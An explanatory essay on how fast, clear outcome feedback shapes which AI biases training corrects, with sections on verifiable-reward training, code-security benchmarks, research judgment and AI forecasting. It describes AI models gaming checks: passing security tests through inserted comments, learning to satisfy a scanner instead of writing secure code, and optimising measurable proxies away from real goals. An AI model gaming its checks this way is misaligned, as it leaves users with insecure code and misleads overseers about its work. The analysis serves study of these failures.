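# How the speed of outcome feedback affects which AI biases get corrected

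## What experience needs in order to correct errors

Outcome feedback is information about what happened after a decision, which people use to judge whether the decision was right. A programmer gets it within seconds when a test fails. A manager who hires someone gets it over months or years, mixed with everything else that affected the new employee's work, and gets none about the applicants who went elsewhere. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give answers in both kinds of setting. Several AI researchers have argued that such systems improve fastest on tasks where people can check the results. If so, their errors should be easiest to correct where outcomes come soon and point clearly to a mistake, and should last longest where outcomes come late, cover only some people, have many causes or never come.

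The claim matters most for bias, which is error that leans the same way across many cases and so does not average out. Random error, or noise, scatters in all directions. If a bathroom scale is typically off by two kilograms, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, averaging a hundred readings cuts the error to about 0.2 kilograms. Averaging does not help with a scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning. The expected squared error of a judgment equals its bias squared plus its variance, and averaging *n* independent judgments divides the variance by *n* but leaves the bias unchanged.

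Making judgments more consistent does not remove a bias either. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments and used it to judge new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, and Kahneman and Klein say the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were inconsistent. But Goldberg fitted the models to the clinicians' opinions, not to the true diagnoses, so if a clinician always gave one test scale too much weight, the model would have done the same. Correcting that bias requires information about which patients really were psychotic. A language model that learns from human writing and human ratings can reproduce human biases in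 the same way.

### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman, who studied the flaws in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and other practitioners, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert but largely agreed. In their account, skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a stored pattern and an answer with it. For recognition to be accurate, the environment has to contain cues with a stable relation to later events, a property they call validity. People also need a chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit had both valid cues and the chance to learn them. They could identify infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how.

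Weather forecasters are the standard example of successful learning from experience. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reviews research showing that when meteorologists gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time. People who feel 90 percent sure of a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time. A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and learns within 24 hours whether it rained. Clinical psychologists and political pundits, by contrast, do only marginally better than novices. A clinician may never know for certain whether a patient had the condition, and the events that follow a political forecast come late and can be interpreted in several ways. Philip Tetlock studied long-term political forecasts over some fifteen years and found that highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

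This contrast is weak evidence about speed, though, because rain tomorrow is also far more predictable than the fate of a government in ten years. Kahneman and Klein attribute Tetlock's result to that unpredictability. Large-scale history is too complex to forecast, so faster feedback would not have helped the experts. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, make the point with roulette. A gambler sees where the ball lands after every spin but can practise for a lifetime without gaining any skill, because nothing on the table predicts the next number. Comparisons of whole professions have the same problem. James Shanteau's 1992 review found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors, but these jobs differ in predictability as well as in feedback.

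Experiments that keep a problem the same and change what people see of its results are more informative. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe experiments of this kind that two of them ran. Participants were given probability problems that people usually get wrong. Their answers became quite accurate when they could watch a simulation produce one outcome after another.

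### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" learning environments in 2001. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and links each outcome to the judgment that it tests. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth's best-known example is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for detecting typhoid fever in its early stages. He felt patients' tongues, forecast typhoid and was invariably right, because his unwashed hands carried the infection from one mouth to the next.

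Hogarth and colleagues later restated the distinction as a comparison between the setting where a person learns and the setting where they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the cases in the two settings match or differ only by chance, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a personnel manager who selects applicants by a test never sees how the low scorers would have performed. The pool of applicants may change without the manager's knowledge, perhaps because the local university has lowered its admission standards. New employees may also get excellent mentors, who improve their performance regardless of how well the test predicts it. More data would help this manager if noise were the only problem, but a larger sample might not help at all with a systematic mismatch.

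Poor feedback can make people overconfident. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) tried to explain why people have great confidence in their judgment when research shows it to be so fallible. Their model, which they summarise in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), shows how someone with poor judgment can still get good results. In an invented example, 100 people apply for a job that 80 of them would do well, and the interviewer's impressions have no predictive value. The interviewer hires 20 people, of whom about 16 do well, and mentors rescue two of the other four. About 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, but nobody observes them. The interviewer sees a success rate of 90 percent and has no way of knowing that choosing at random would have done as well. Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could become overconfident in this way, and stay so, under a wide range of conditions.

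Evidence that a judgment is unreliable does not always reduce confidence in it. While serving in the Israeli army's psychological research unit, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he understood each one. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had negligible predictive value, but he felt just as sure afterward. People also do not reliably notice what kind of environment they are in. *Unable to Tell Kind from Wicked Environments* (2018) reports four experiments in which people were insensitive to whether outcome feedback was worth having.

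### Five properties of outcome feedback

"Good feedback" covers several things that can go wrong separately. Five properties keep them apart.

| Property | Question | Next-day rain forecast | Hiring after an interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | How soon does the outcome arrive? | Within 24 hours | After months or years |
| Clarity | Does the outcome show plainly whether the decision was right? | Yes: rain fell or it did not | Often not: supervisors can disagree about good work |
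| Coverage | Do people see outcomes for every option? | Yes: the weather comes whatever the forecast was | No: only for the people hired |
| Attribution | Can people trace the result to the decision? | Yes: a forecast does not change the weather | Partly: mentors, colleagues and luck also matter |
| Uptake | Does the result reach someone who can change the judgment or the model? | Yes: the forecaster sees it | Not always: the interviewer may never hear |

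Experience can fail to correct errors when even one of these conditions is missing. The typhoid physician saw prompt and unmistakable outcomes but attributed them to the wrong cause. Shopkeepers get incomplete feedback. A shopkeeper with unsold stock knows exactly how many customers wanted a product, but one who sold out knows only that demand was higher than the stock. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which people who learned from such records came to underestimate demand, even with training in supply-chain management and incentives to be accurate.

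Predictability is separate from all five. Roulette players get excellent outcome feedback but have nothing to learn from it, so a persistent error in a long-range forecast may be due more to the subject's unpredictability than to the delay in feedback.

### Three routes to correction

An AI model's error can disappear or stop doing harm because training corrects it, a developer fixes it, or users and firms abandon the product.

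Training scores a model's answers and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine those answers, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as running a test suite or comparing the answer with a known one, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. Training needs very large numbers of scored answers, so each check must take few resources. It can still use outcomes that took years to arrive if someone has kept records of old cases, but the world may have changed in the meantime. Kahneman and Klein list that danger among the limits on any decision algorithm, along with the need for a reliable, measurable criterion and a body of similar cases.

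A developer's repair starts when somebody notices wrong answers and reports them to the developers. They may retrain the model on corrected examples, rewrite its standing instructions, add a filter or restore an earlier version. One convincing case is sometimes enough to prompt a repair, so this process needs far fewer outcomes than training does. But it depends heavily on developers acting on reports, because the people harmed by wrong answers can seldom change the model themselves. Bias is also harder to notice than an obvious mistake, because each biased answer may look reasonable by itself. The bias shows only across many cases or in an audit that compares answers on matched inputs.

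When users and firms drop a product, its model affects fewer decisions but keeps its faults. Switching helps only if customers see bad results, connect them with the product and find an alternative without the same fault. It therefore does little against shared errors, which are mistakes that several models make on the same cases.

All three routes depend on people or on systems that people set up, which is where the comparison with human experts fails. A nurse who misjudges one infant can remember the case when the next one arrives, but a deployed model normally handles the next case with the same parameters, however many outcomes have come in since. It learns from its own cases only if someone collects the outcomes and retrains it, or gives it a memory, such as a file of notes that software adds to its later inputs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrates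 the difference with robots. People need very little training to operate today's robot hardware by remote control, but without a model that learns as people do, developers have to go out to a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry. An environment that is kind to a human expert may therefore correct none of a model's errors, simply because the model doesn't learn from the outcomes.

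Machines have the advantage in other respects. Retraining can correct every copy of a model, whereas each clinician has to learn the lesson separately. Algorithms also use weak cues more consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which statistical predictions beat clinicians' judgments in 63, matched them in 65 and did worse in 8. But someone needs a record of outcomes before they can find the right weights for those cues.

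Learners can also build on what others have discovered, which Larrick and Feiler call collective learning. Medical students start from the results of thousands of past studies, and a language model trained on the written record has a similar advantage. But the model also picks up the record's mistakes, which can last as long as bloodletting, a practice doctors accepted for centuries.

The owners of a frozen model can develop the overconfidence that Einhorn and Hogarth described when they see the model succeed, although the model itself cannot. If a firm follows software's advice on whom to hire and 18 of 20 recruits succeed, it has no better reason to trust the software than the interviewer had to trust their own judgment.

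### From measurable goals to verifiable tasks

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, gave a version of the argument that has been influential among AI researchers. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the kind of society he hopes for, cannot proceed by trial and error. The same contrast holds between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising reported life satisfaction and helping someone live a good life. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies. He expects that people will use measurable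 proxies for what they care about, and that strong optimisation will eventually make the proxies diverge from the real goals.

That is a stronger claim than the one about slow correction. If Christiano is right, training on short-term measures not only leaves old errors uncorrected but also produces new bias, because it steadily pushes behaviour towards whatever scores well.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei (2025) turned the same idea into a rule for predicting progress. Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily people can verify solutions. By Wei's criteria, a task is easy to verify when people agree on what counts as a good solution, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, scores closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A new diet meets these criteria poorly, because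 anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether that benefits a population.

Wei's list includes speed and clarity but not coverage, attribution or uptake. A training environment supplies those three almost automatically, whereas hiring and medicine do not. In training, the model can try any option (coverage), each score belongs to a particular answer (attribution), and the result directly updates the model's parameters (uptake).

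Wei's main evidence is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to verify. But Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains many easily verified tasks and very few hard-to-verify ones to compare them with.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), also an AI researcher, argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify its steps, as in typing or bookkeeping. For today's AI, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he names verifiability instead. A system has to be able to start a new attempt, make a great many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Wei and Karpathy are both explaining which skills AI acquires. Whether a bias persists is a separate question, because a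 model can become very capable at a task and still keep a bias that no check penalises.

The most serious objection is that skills may transfer. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo argued to Christiano that developers will train systems to reason well on tasks with short feedback loops, and that the systems will then apply that reasoning to tasks with long ones. He asked why a system that understands the world well would keep pursuing easily measured goals. Christiano accepted that skills might well carry over to longer horizons and called the matter a wide-open empirical question. But learning to predict or plan further ahead does not by itself teach a system to pursue what nobody measured. Christiano saw many plausible ways for systems to handle longer horizons without giving better answers by human standards.

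Which tasks can be checked also changes as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) tested 12 models spanning three years of development on one research-reproduction task. The earliest models came nowhere near a correct answer, so an automatic check had no partial success to score, and the task would have looked unverifiable. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Wei points out that reading through a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but someone who has already written enough test cases can check any proposed solution quickly.

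## Programming: failed tests, security holes and research judgment

Programming allows a closer comparison than weather forecasting and clinical psychology do, because one short program can contain two kinds of error that are discovered at very different speeds. If the program does not work, a test fails within seconds. If it works but has a security hole, it may run for years before an attacker finds the hole, and the owner may not notice even then. Researchers can measure both kinds of error in the same code, written by the same model.

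### How training on verifiable rewards works

Developers have improved models' programming largely by training them on verifiable rewards. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model first writes several different answers to the same task. An automatic check then gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any. Next, the training software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's own reward, which gives the answer's "advantage". For answer *i* in a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*,

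advantage of *i* = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

Finally, the software adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight programs and six pass. The average reward is 0.75, so each passing program has an advantage of +0.25 and each failing one has −0.75. Many versions of the method also divide by the spread of the rewards or limit the size of each update, but this doesn't change which programs are reinforced. If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

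Now suppose that five of the six working programs contain a security hole that no test covers. The secure program and the five insecure ones all get the same advantage, so the training does not favour the secure one. The insecure approach may even pull further ahead, simply because it is more common. A simplified model shows how. Imagine that the model chooses among a few fixed approaches, each with an adjustable weight, and that an approach's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weight. The average update to each weight is then proportional to

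*p* × (*r* − *R*)

where *p* is the approach's current probability, *r* is its reward and *R* is the average reward. The insecure approach gains 5/8 × 1/4, or about 0.16, and the secure one gains 1/8 × 1/4, or about 0.03. The ratio of insecure to secure programs keeps rising until every program passes its tests. At that point the updates stop, with the hole still there.

A real model has no separate weight for each approach. Training on one task changes its answers to others, so security can improve as a side effect if secure coding practices also help programs pass their tests. For example, a missing check on the size of an input can crash a program as well as expose it to attack. But many security holes don't affect ordinary use, so functional tests do nothing to correct them.

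### Working code and secure code

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, measured both kinds of error in 380,800 programs. They tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions of each family. Anyone can download the parameters of five of the families (they are "open-weight"), while Google and OpenAI keep theirs private. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks in a benchmark called CWEval, which covers 31 types of security weakness in five programming languages. Each task describes what a function should do, without mentioning security, and the model writes the function. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness.

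The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that would pass a customer's tests but are still open to attack. Among the newest flagship models, it ranged from 13 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second gap, for fifty attempts, is roughly the share of tasks where fifty tries produce a working program but never a secure one. The table shows how many percentage points each gap moved between a family's oldest and newest flagship.

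| Family | Oldest and newest flagship | Change with one attempt | Change with fifty attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 | No significant change |
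| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |

In every model family, the newest flagship wrote more secure code than the oldest, but no family closed the gap. OpenAI's gap shrank the most, from 30 percent to 13 percent. All of that improvement came with the middle version, GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not narrow the gap further.

The share of Google's AI-written programs that worked rose from 69 to 94 percent, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from roughly 38 to 66 percent. The gap between the two shares barely moved, but the proportion of working programs with a security hole fell from about 44 to 30 percent. CWEval is older than most of these models, so its tasks may have entered their training data and inflated the gains. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that this could not explain the weaknesses that remain.

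An earlier study, *Smarter, but Not Safer* by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, was more pessimistic. It ran the same benchmark on four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. Functional correctness had levelled off above 90 percent in all three families, while security improved more slowly. The study described the gap between correctness and security as narrowing marginally for GPT and Claude and not at all for Llama, the only open-weight family. In the later results, the gap narrowed in all five open-weight families, which suggests that Llama was not typical. "Marginal" also seems to understate GPT's improvement. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that GPT's gap in the earlier study fell from 36 percent to 14.4 percent with one attempt per task, which is close to their own result.

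CWEval's tasks are functions of about ten lines. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents larger jobs in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* and found a much wider gap between how often the code worked and how often it was also secure. They collected 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one. In some tasks they removed only the affected functions, in others whole files or a large part of the project. The agent had to write the missing code from a description that covered only what that code should do. Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and was secure, at 25.1 percent, and the others ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 percent.

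One attempt by Kimi-K3 shows how a security hole can get past functional tests. The task was to rebuild a service that imports data archives in YAML format. The agent read eleven files, wrote 207 lines of code and compiled the project. It then wrote its own test with 27 checks, found and fixed a bug involving corrupt archives, and expanded the test to 33 checks. The finished code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the YAML reader the agent chose lets an uploaded file specify which software objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the reader and passed every test.

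These rates do not describe everyday programming, because Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and vulnerabilities whose fixes touched many files and lines when choosing from public records. Every task is also based on code that originally had a security hole, so the results do not show that AI writes less secure code than people do. The agents may have copied some of their errors from the original code. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced that code from memory, including the vulnerability.

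All six agents failed to secure the same 252 of the 450 tasks, or 56 percent. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, the figure would have been about 24 percent. Some tasks are probably harder for every model, but a firm that switches supplier may still have the same security hole. Using several models together would help somewhat, because at least one agent secured each of 198 tasks, while Claude Fable 5 alone secured 113.

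### Holes that persist and holes that return

Some weaknesses have hardly improved. In log injection, a program copies text from a user into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add forged entries. Santos de Moura and colleagues found this hole in nearly all the working programs for the relevant tasks, across model families and versions. HTTP response splitting, in which stray line breaks let an attacker control part of a web server's reply, was almost as common, and only OpenAI's models did appreciably better.

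Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because removing line breaks takes a single step and GPT-5 avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs. A more plausible explanation is that a functional test using ordinary text gives the same result whether or not the program removes line breaks.

A comparison between programming languages supports this. Many web services identify users by signed tokens, and a program that checks a token should accept only the intended signing method. Across all 32 models, this restriction was missing from 73 percent of the working programs in Go and 71 percent in C, but only 4 percent in Python. The Python library won't read a token unless the program specifies the method, so a Python program without the restriction fails immediately. The equivalent program in Go or C runs normally, so nobody notices the omission.

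This is the best evidence in these studies that quick feedback matters, because the models and the mistake are the same and the main difference is how visible the mistake is. The comparison is small, though, because CWEval has only one or two tasks for several of its weaknesses. It also doesn't show how the models acquired the habit. They may have learned it from quick feedback on their own failed tests, or copied it from Python programmers who had received quick feedback themselves, because the library forced them to name the method.

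Library designers can also remove a security hole without anyone having to learn about it. Among working programs that read YAML files, 80 percent of those in Python were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript. The Python tasks came with an unsafe reader, which most programs used, while the JavaScript reader is safe by default.

Improvements in security do not always last. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never made integer-overflow errors, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models. Programs written by OpenAI's newest models sometimes read past the end of a block of memory, a mistake absent from GPT-4o's working programs. Another weakness returned in the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek because their code was more sophisticated. Older models' code searched a text for the exact words a user typed,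 while the newer code treats those words as a search pattern, so an attacker can enter a pattern that takes the computer an enormous amount of time to process.

A developer who ran only functional tests before upgrading would see no sign of these changes. Those tests would also miss the loss of security from choosing a smaller, less expensive model. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, writes working code almost as often as V4 Pro but secure code less often. Public rankings offer little help because they rely mainly on functional tests. Customers may not notice the problem when they use the product either. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite research in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The interviewer was misled in a similar way, when successful recruits seemed to confirm a worthless judgment.

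### Prompts that mention security

A simpler explanation for insecure code is that nobody asked for secure code. Wu and colleagues tested this by rerunning four of the agents on all 450 tasks, with one sentence added to each task asking the agent to make its work secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Agent | Working and secure, original request | Working and secure, with the reminder |
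| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the agents, the reminder closed between about a fifth and just over a third of the gap between working code and secure code, with little change in how often their code worked. So the wording of the request explains part of the gap, but even with the reminder, the agents did not write secure code for most tasks.

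The improvement also shows that these agents could write safer code than they did by default. This is roughly what we would expect if training had given them the relevant knowledge but rarely penalised them for not using it. A reminder helps only users who think to give one, and the growing number of vibe coders, who describe what they want and never read the code, are among the least likely to do so.

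Some of the remaining failures may not be the model's fault. In the original runs, the six agents together secured 34.3 percent of the tasks involving memory safety, where the defence is usually a check inside the code. They secured only 0.7 percent of those involving information exposure, where the program reveals data it should withhold, and the reminder made little difference to these tasks. A human programmer with the same description could not be certain who was allowed to see which data. They might choose the more restrictive option or ask someone, but the agents could not ask because Wu and colleagues had switched off the tools for doing so.

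Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a by-product of writing it well, and suggest that the field's focus on training agents to pass tests could be responsible. Their experiment compares models that were already trained, so it cannot confirm that cause. The explanation does fit their results, since agents did best on weaknesses where security overlaps with ordinary good programming.

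### Adding attacks to the check

The obvious remedy is to add security tests to training. In the earlier example, only one of the eight programs both worked and was secure. If a program must pass both kinds of test to earn a reward, the average reward is 0.125, so the secure program has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. Training then favours the secure approach, whereas before it gave all the working programs the same advantage.

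This works only if the model sometimes writes a secure program. If 99 percent of its attempts have the hole, a group of eight will include a secure one only about 8 percent of the time. The other groups contain no success to reinforce. For a weakness as widespread as log injection, developers may therefore need to train the model on secure examples first. Santos de Moura and colleagues point to SafeCoder, a 2024 method by Jingxuan He and colleagues that does this. Models trained with it wrote more secure code for the types of weakness in the training data and could still write working programs. Many other methods improve security but make the programs less likely to work.

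Writing the tests takes far more effort than running them. Wu and colleagues began with 326 candidate vulnerabilities and kept 150. Five security experts used public records to rewrite the tests for these, designing each security test to attack the running program from outside. A test suite qualified only if the original code passed the functional tests and failed the security test, and the repaired code passed both. The experts could do this because somebody had already found and fixed each hole. With these tests, a computer can produce on demand an outcome that may have taken years to arrive, but the tests do not cover undiscovered holes.

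### When the check is wrong

A quick check can also be unreliable. Many of the security tests that Wu and colleagues started with examined a program's text rather than its behaviour, so a program could sometimes pass by including certain comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. To rule this out, the team pasted the lines of the real repair into each vulnerable program as comments and required the new security tests to reject it. Even a good security test can mislead by itself, because a program that does nothing withstands every attack. Wu and colleagues therefore count a task as a success only if the code also works.

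Automatic scanners, which search code for known insecure patterns, can miss most insecure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an evaluation of programs by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18.46 percent of samples, while people who inspected the samples found it in 73.84 percent. If developers used such a scanner as the training reward, the insecure code it missed would receive the same reward as secure code. A model might also learn to pass the scanner more easily than it learns to write secure code.

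That would be a small example of the divergence Christiano predicted between measurable proxies and real goals. A faulty check can make an error more common, which is worse than having no check and leaving the error as it was. The training numbers would not reveal the problem, because the measured share of secure programs would rise whether the code became more secure or only passed the check more often. Telling these apart requires a second, independent test, such as attacking the running program or having a person carefully read some of the code.

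Functional tests have the same limitation on a smaller scale. Passing them shows only that a program behaves correctly on the inputs somebody thought to try, so Santos de Moura and colleagues call such code "functionally plausible" rather than correct. Cannavale and colleagues cite work on the EvalPlus benchmark that found standard coding benchmarks severely overestimated models' abilities because they contained too few tests.

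### Research work without quick checks

Much of the work around programming has no test suite. For example, a researcher has to decide which experiment to run, and may not learn for months whether the decision was good. If Ngo is right that reasoning skills carry over from tasks with short feedback loops to those with long ones, the lack of quick checks in research matters less than it seems.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is a useful source because it now measures both kinds of work. It publishes a widely shared plot of models' "time horizons", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do the same task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially,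 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems solid, even though the horizons are uncertain. METR estimates a task's length from the average time of the people who completed it, and uses a rougher estimate if nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. That bias might also affect the doubling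 time.

Models did less well on tasks that called for judgment. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results are consistent with the idea that skill develops fastest where work can be checked quickly.

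Neither result proves that slow feedback is the cause. Designing a good evaluation may be difficult for other reasons, and "useful" is a single threshold that does not show how close the best designs came. The scores are also expert opinions. To find out whether an evaluation was useful, METR would have to run it and see whether it revealed anything that mattered, so the researchers' own judgment in this area gets slow feedback too, although they at least know what they need.

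Other evidence suggests the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that METR's results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, but that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

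A more informative test would separate research judgment from programming skill. Models and human experts could choose experiments and draw conclusions on the same problems, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. If the models did as well as the experts, that would support Ngo's view, because researchers seldom find out quickly whether they chose a good experiment.

Even that test would cover only part of research. To compare the results, evaluators would have to score them, so they would need to set the goal in advance. Someone designing an evaluation for METR also has to decide what is worth measuring, and nothing in the task determines that. Models could therefore become very good at choosing experiments for goals that people can score while remaining less reliable at choosing the goals.

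Developers can also train models on tasks that ordinary tests do not cover, by using forecasting questions whose answers are now known or by having another model grade the work. Forecasting questions can provide a reward only after the events have happened, and a grading model's rewards depend on its judgment.

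## Forecasting: questions that resolve on a date

A good forecasting question gets a clear answer on a known date. For example, "Will OpenAI file to sell shares to the public before March 15, 2026?" can be answered yes or no once that date has passed. The answer comes regardless of what the forecaster predicted, and the forecast seldom influences it. Unlike feedback in research or hiring, feedback in forecasting lacks only speed, so it gives some idea of how much delay matters by itself.

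### Scoring a probability

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event an 80 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky. It takes many forecasts to tell which. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

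The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a forecast *p* of an event,

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Take a forecaster who gives 100 events an 80 percent chance each, when only 60 of them happen. The score is 0.04 on each of those 60 and 0.64 on each of the other 40, for an average of 0.28. Saying 60 percent every time would have scored 0.24. Even saying 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster correctly sees that the events are more likely than not and still does worse than someone who knows nothing. In general, if events happen with frequency *q*, the average score is

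*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part comes from how unpredictable the events are, given what the forecaster knows. The second is the square of the bias, here 0.2² = 0.04.

The second part is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A reward of 1 for picking the correct side and 0 otherwise lacks this property, because a model will average 0.6 on these events whether its forecast is 60 or 99 percent. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that training on such a reward will make models overconfident.

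Each outcome settles one question, but detecting a bias in the forecaster takes many outcomes. If events forecast at 80 percent happen 60 percent of the time, the gap after 25 events is about twice the standard error, roughly enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Detecting a gap of five percentage points takes about 400 events.

### AI forecasters against people

AI systems now forecast short-term questions better than the public and about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems and people on rounds of 500 questions about future events. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the rest from databases on subjects such as economic statistics, share prices and armed conflicts. The median member of the public once ranked second, behind only the superforecasters,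 who had exceptional records in earlier tournaments. By October 2025 the public had fallen to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, though the superforecasters still led every model.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6 on market questions in August, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. On this scale, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50 percent scores 50.

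This comparison includes little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, counts 39 superforecasters, who made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 market questions from that round that have resolved. AI systems have answered as many as 3,076. Everyone also saw the market's price for each question, which is already a good forecast. Submitting that price unchanged would score about 70.9. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. For many entrants, then, the market score mostly reflects how well they use a crowd's forecast.

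The forecasting website Metaculus runs a live tournament, FutureEval, with a fresher human comparison. In its spring 2026 season, AI systems ("bots") forecast 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same ones. *FutureEval spring results* explains that Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and then compared a team of the ten best bots with the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

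100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened ÷ professionals' probability of it)

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
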